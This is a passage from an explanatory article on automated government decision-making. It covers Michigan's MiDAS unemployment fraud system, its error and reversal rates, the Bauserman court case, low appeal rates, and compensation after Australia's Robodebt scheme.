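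From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act, including government agencies, to describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This may help journalists and lawyers find out which systems exist, but it will help people who receive unexpected debt notices less, because they are unlikely to start by reading a privacy policy.

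### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for false claims. When the system found a discrepancy, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, issue a finding of fraud and impose a penalty, in many cases without any employee looking at the file. Penalties could reach four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

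Michigan's full review of MiDAS cases covered 62,784 findings of fraud that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS had decided 40,195 of them alone, and the state reversed 85% of those. The state reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which MiDAS had referred to an investigator. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

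The state said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, not the share of alleged debts that did not exist. Still, some people who had made an honest mistake on a form had to pay a fraud penalty.

Human review does little good if the reviewer applies the same faulty rule as the computer. The investigators' record in Michigan is almost as troubling as the computer's, partly because they worked with the same averages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them over 13 weeks to show that a person had worked while claiming benefits. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would seem to have earned $500 in every week of it. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency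 making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the first half of the investigators' cases, this method accounted for 72% of the reversals.

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits after leaving his job at a manufacturer. In December 2014 the unemployment agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it finally accepted that he had been entitled to every payment, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money.

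He and others sued for damages, arguing that the agency had taken their property without the fair procedure that Michigan's constitution guarantees. The agency replied that they could have used the ordinary appeals system. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges sided with the claimants. The majority held that a person can seek damages from the state for breaking the constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. The appeals system was not adequate because it dealt with whether a person was entitled to benefits, while the claimants were complaining about how the agency had taken their money.

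The majority cited Hohfeld's point that one person's right is another's duty, and reasoned that a right nobody can enforce is only a hope. Justice Clement dissented because she thought the claim failed the test that Michigan's lower courts had been using. Justices Viviano and Zahra went further, objecting that only the legislature may create a claim for damages. They have a point about who should decide how to spend public money, but without such a claim the state could have seized money first and checked later, and at worst would have had to give it back. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the claimants' account as true. The state settled that autumn for $20 million.

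### Appeals that nobody made

Everyone with a MiDAS fraud finding had a right to appeal, but few did. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from those years, or about 7%. The state later reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, most of which would still stand if it had waited for people to complain.

Some people did not know there was anything to appeal. Teddy Broe, another claimant in Bauserman's case, had stopped collecting benefits, so he no longer checked the online account where the agency sent its notices. By the time he found out, his debt had grown to more than $8,000, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as too late. According to the claimants, the questionnaires also did not explain why the agency suspected them, which made it hard to respond.

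A low rate of appeals is poor evidence that a system works. It can mean that the decisions are right, or that people never saw them, could not find their old payslips, or assumed that the government must be correct.

Compensation has the same weakness if people have to ask for it. About 125,000 people registered for the new Robodebt settlement and will receive an average of A$3,800 each. Those who missed the May 2026 deadline will get nothing from it, including anyone who had learned to ignore government letters about debts. By contrast, the government refunded the unlawful debts themselves without waiting for people to claim.

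When software applies one rule to thousands of people, a single successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects them all, and the agency's records should show which cases relied on that rule. Once one claimant in Michigan had proved that quarterly wages did not show what he earned in a particular week, the agency could have searched for every other finding based on the same method and stopped collecting money based on those findings until it had checked them.
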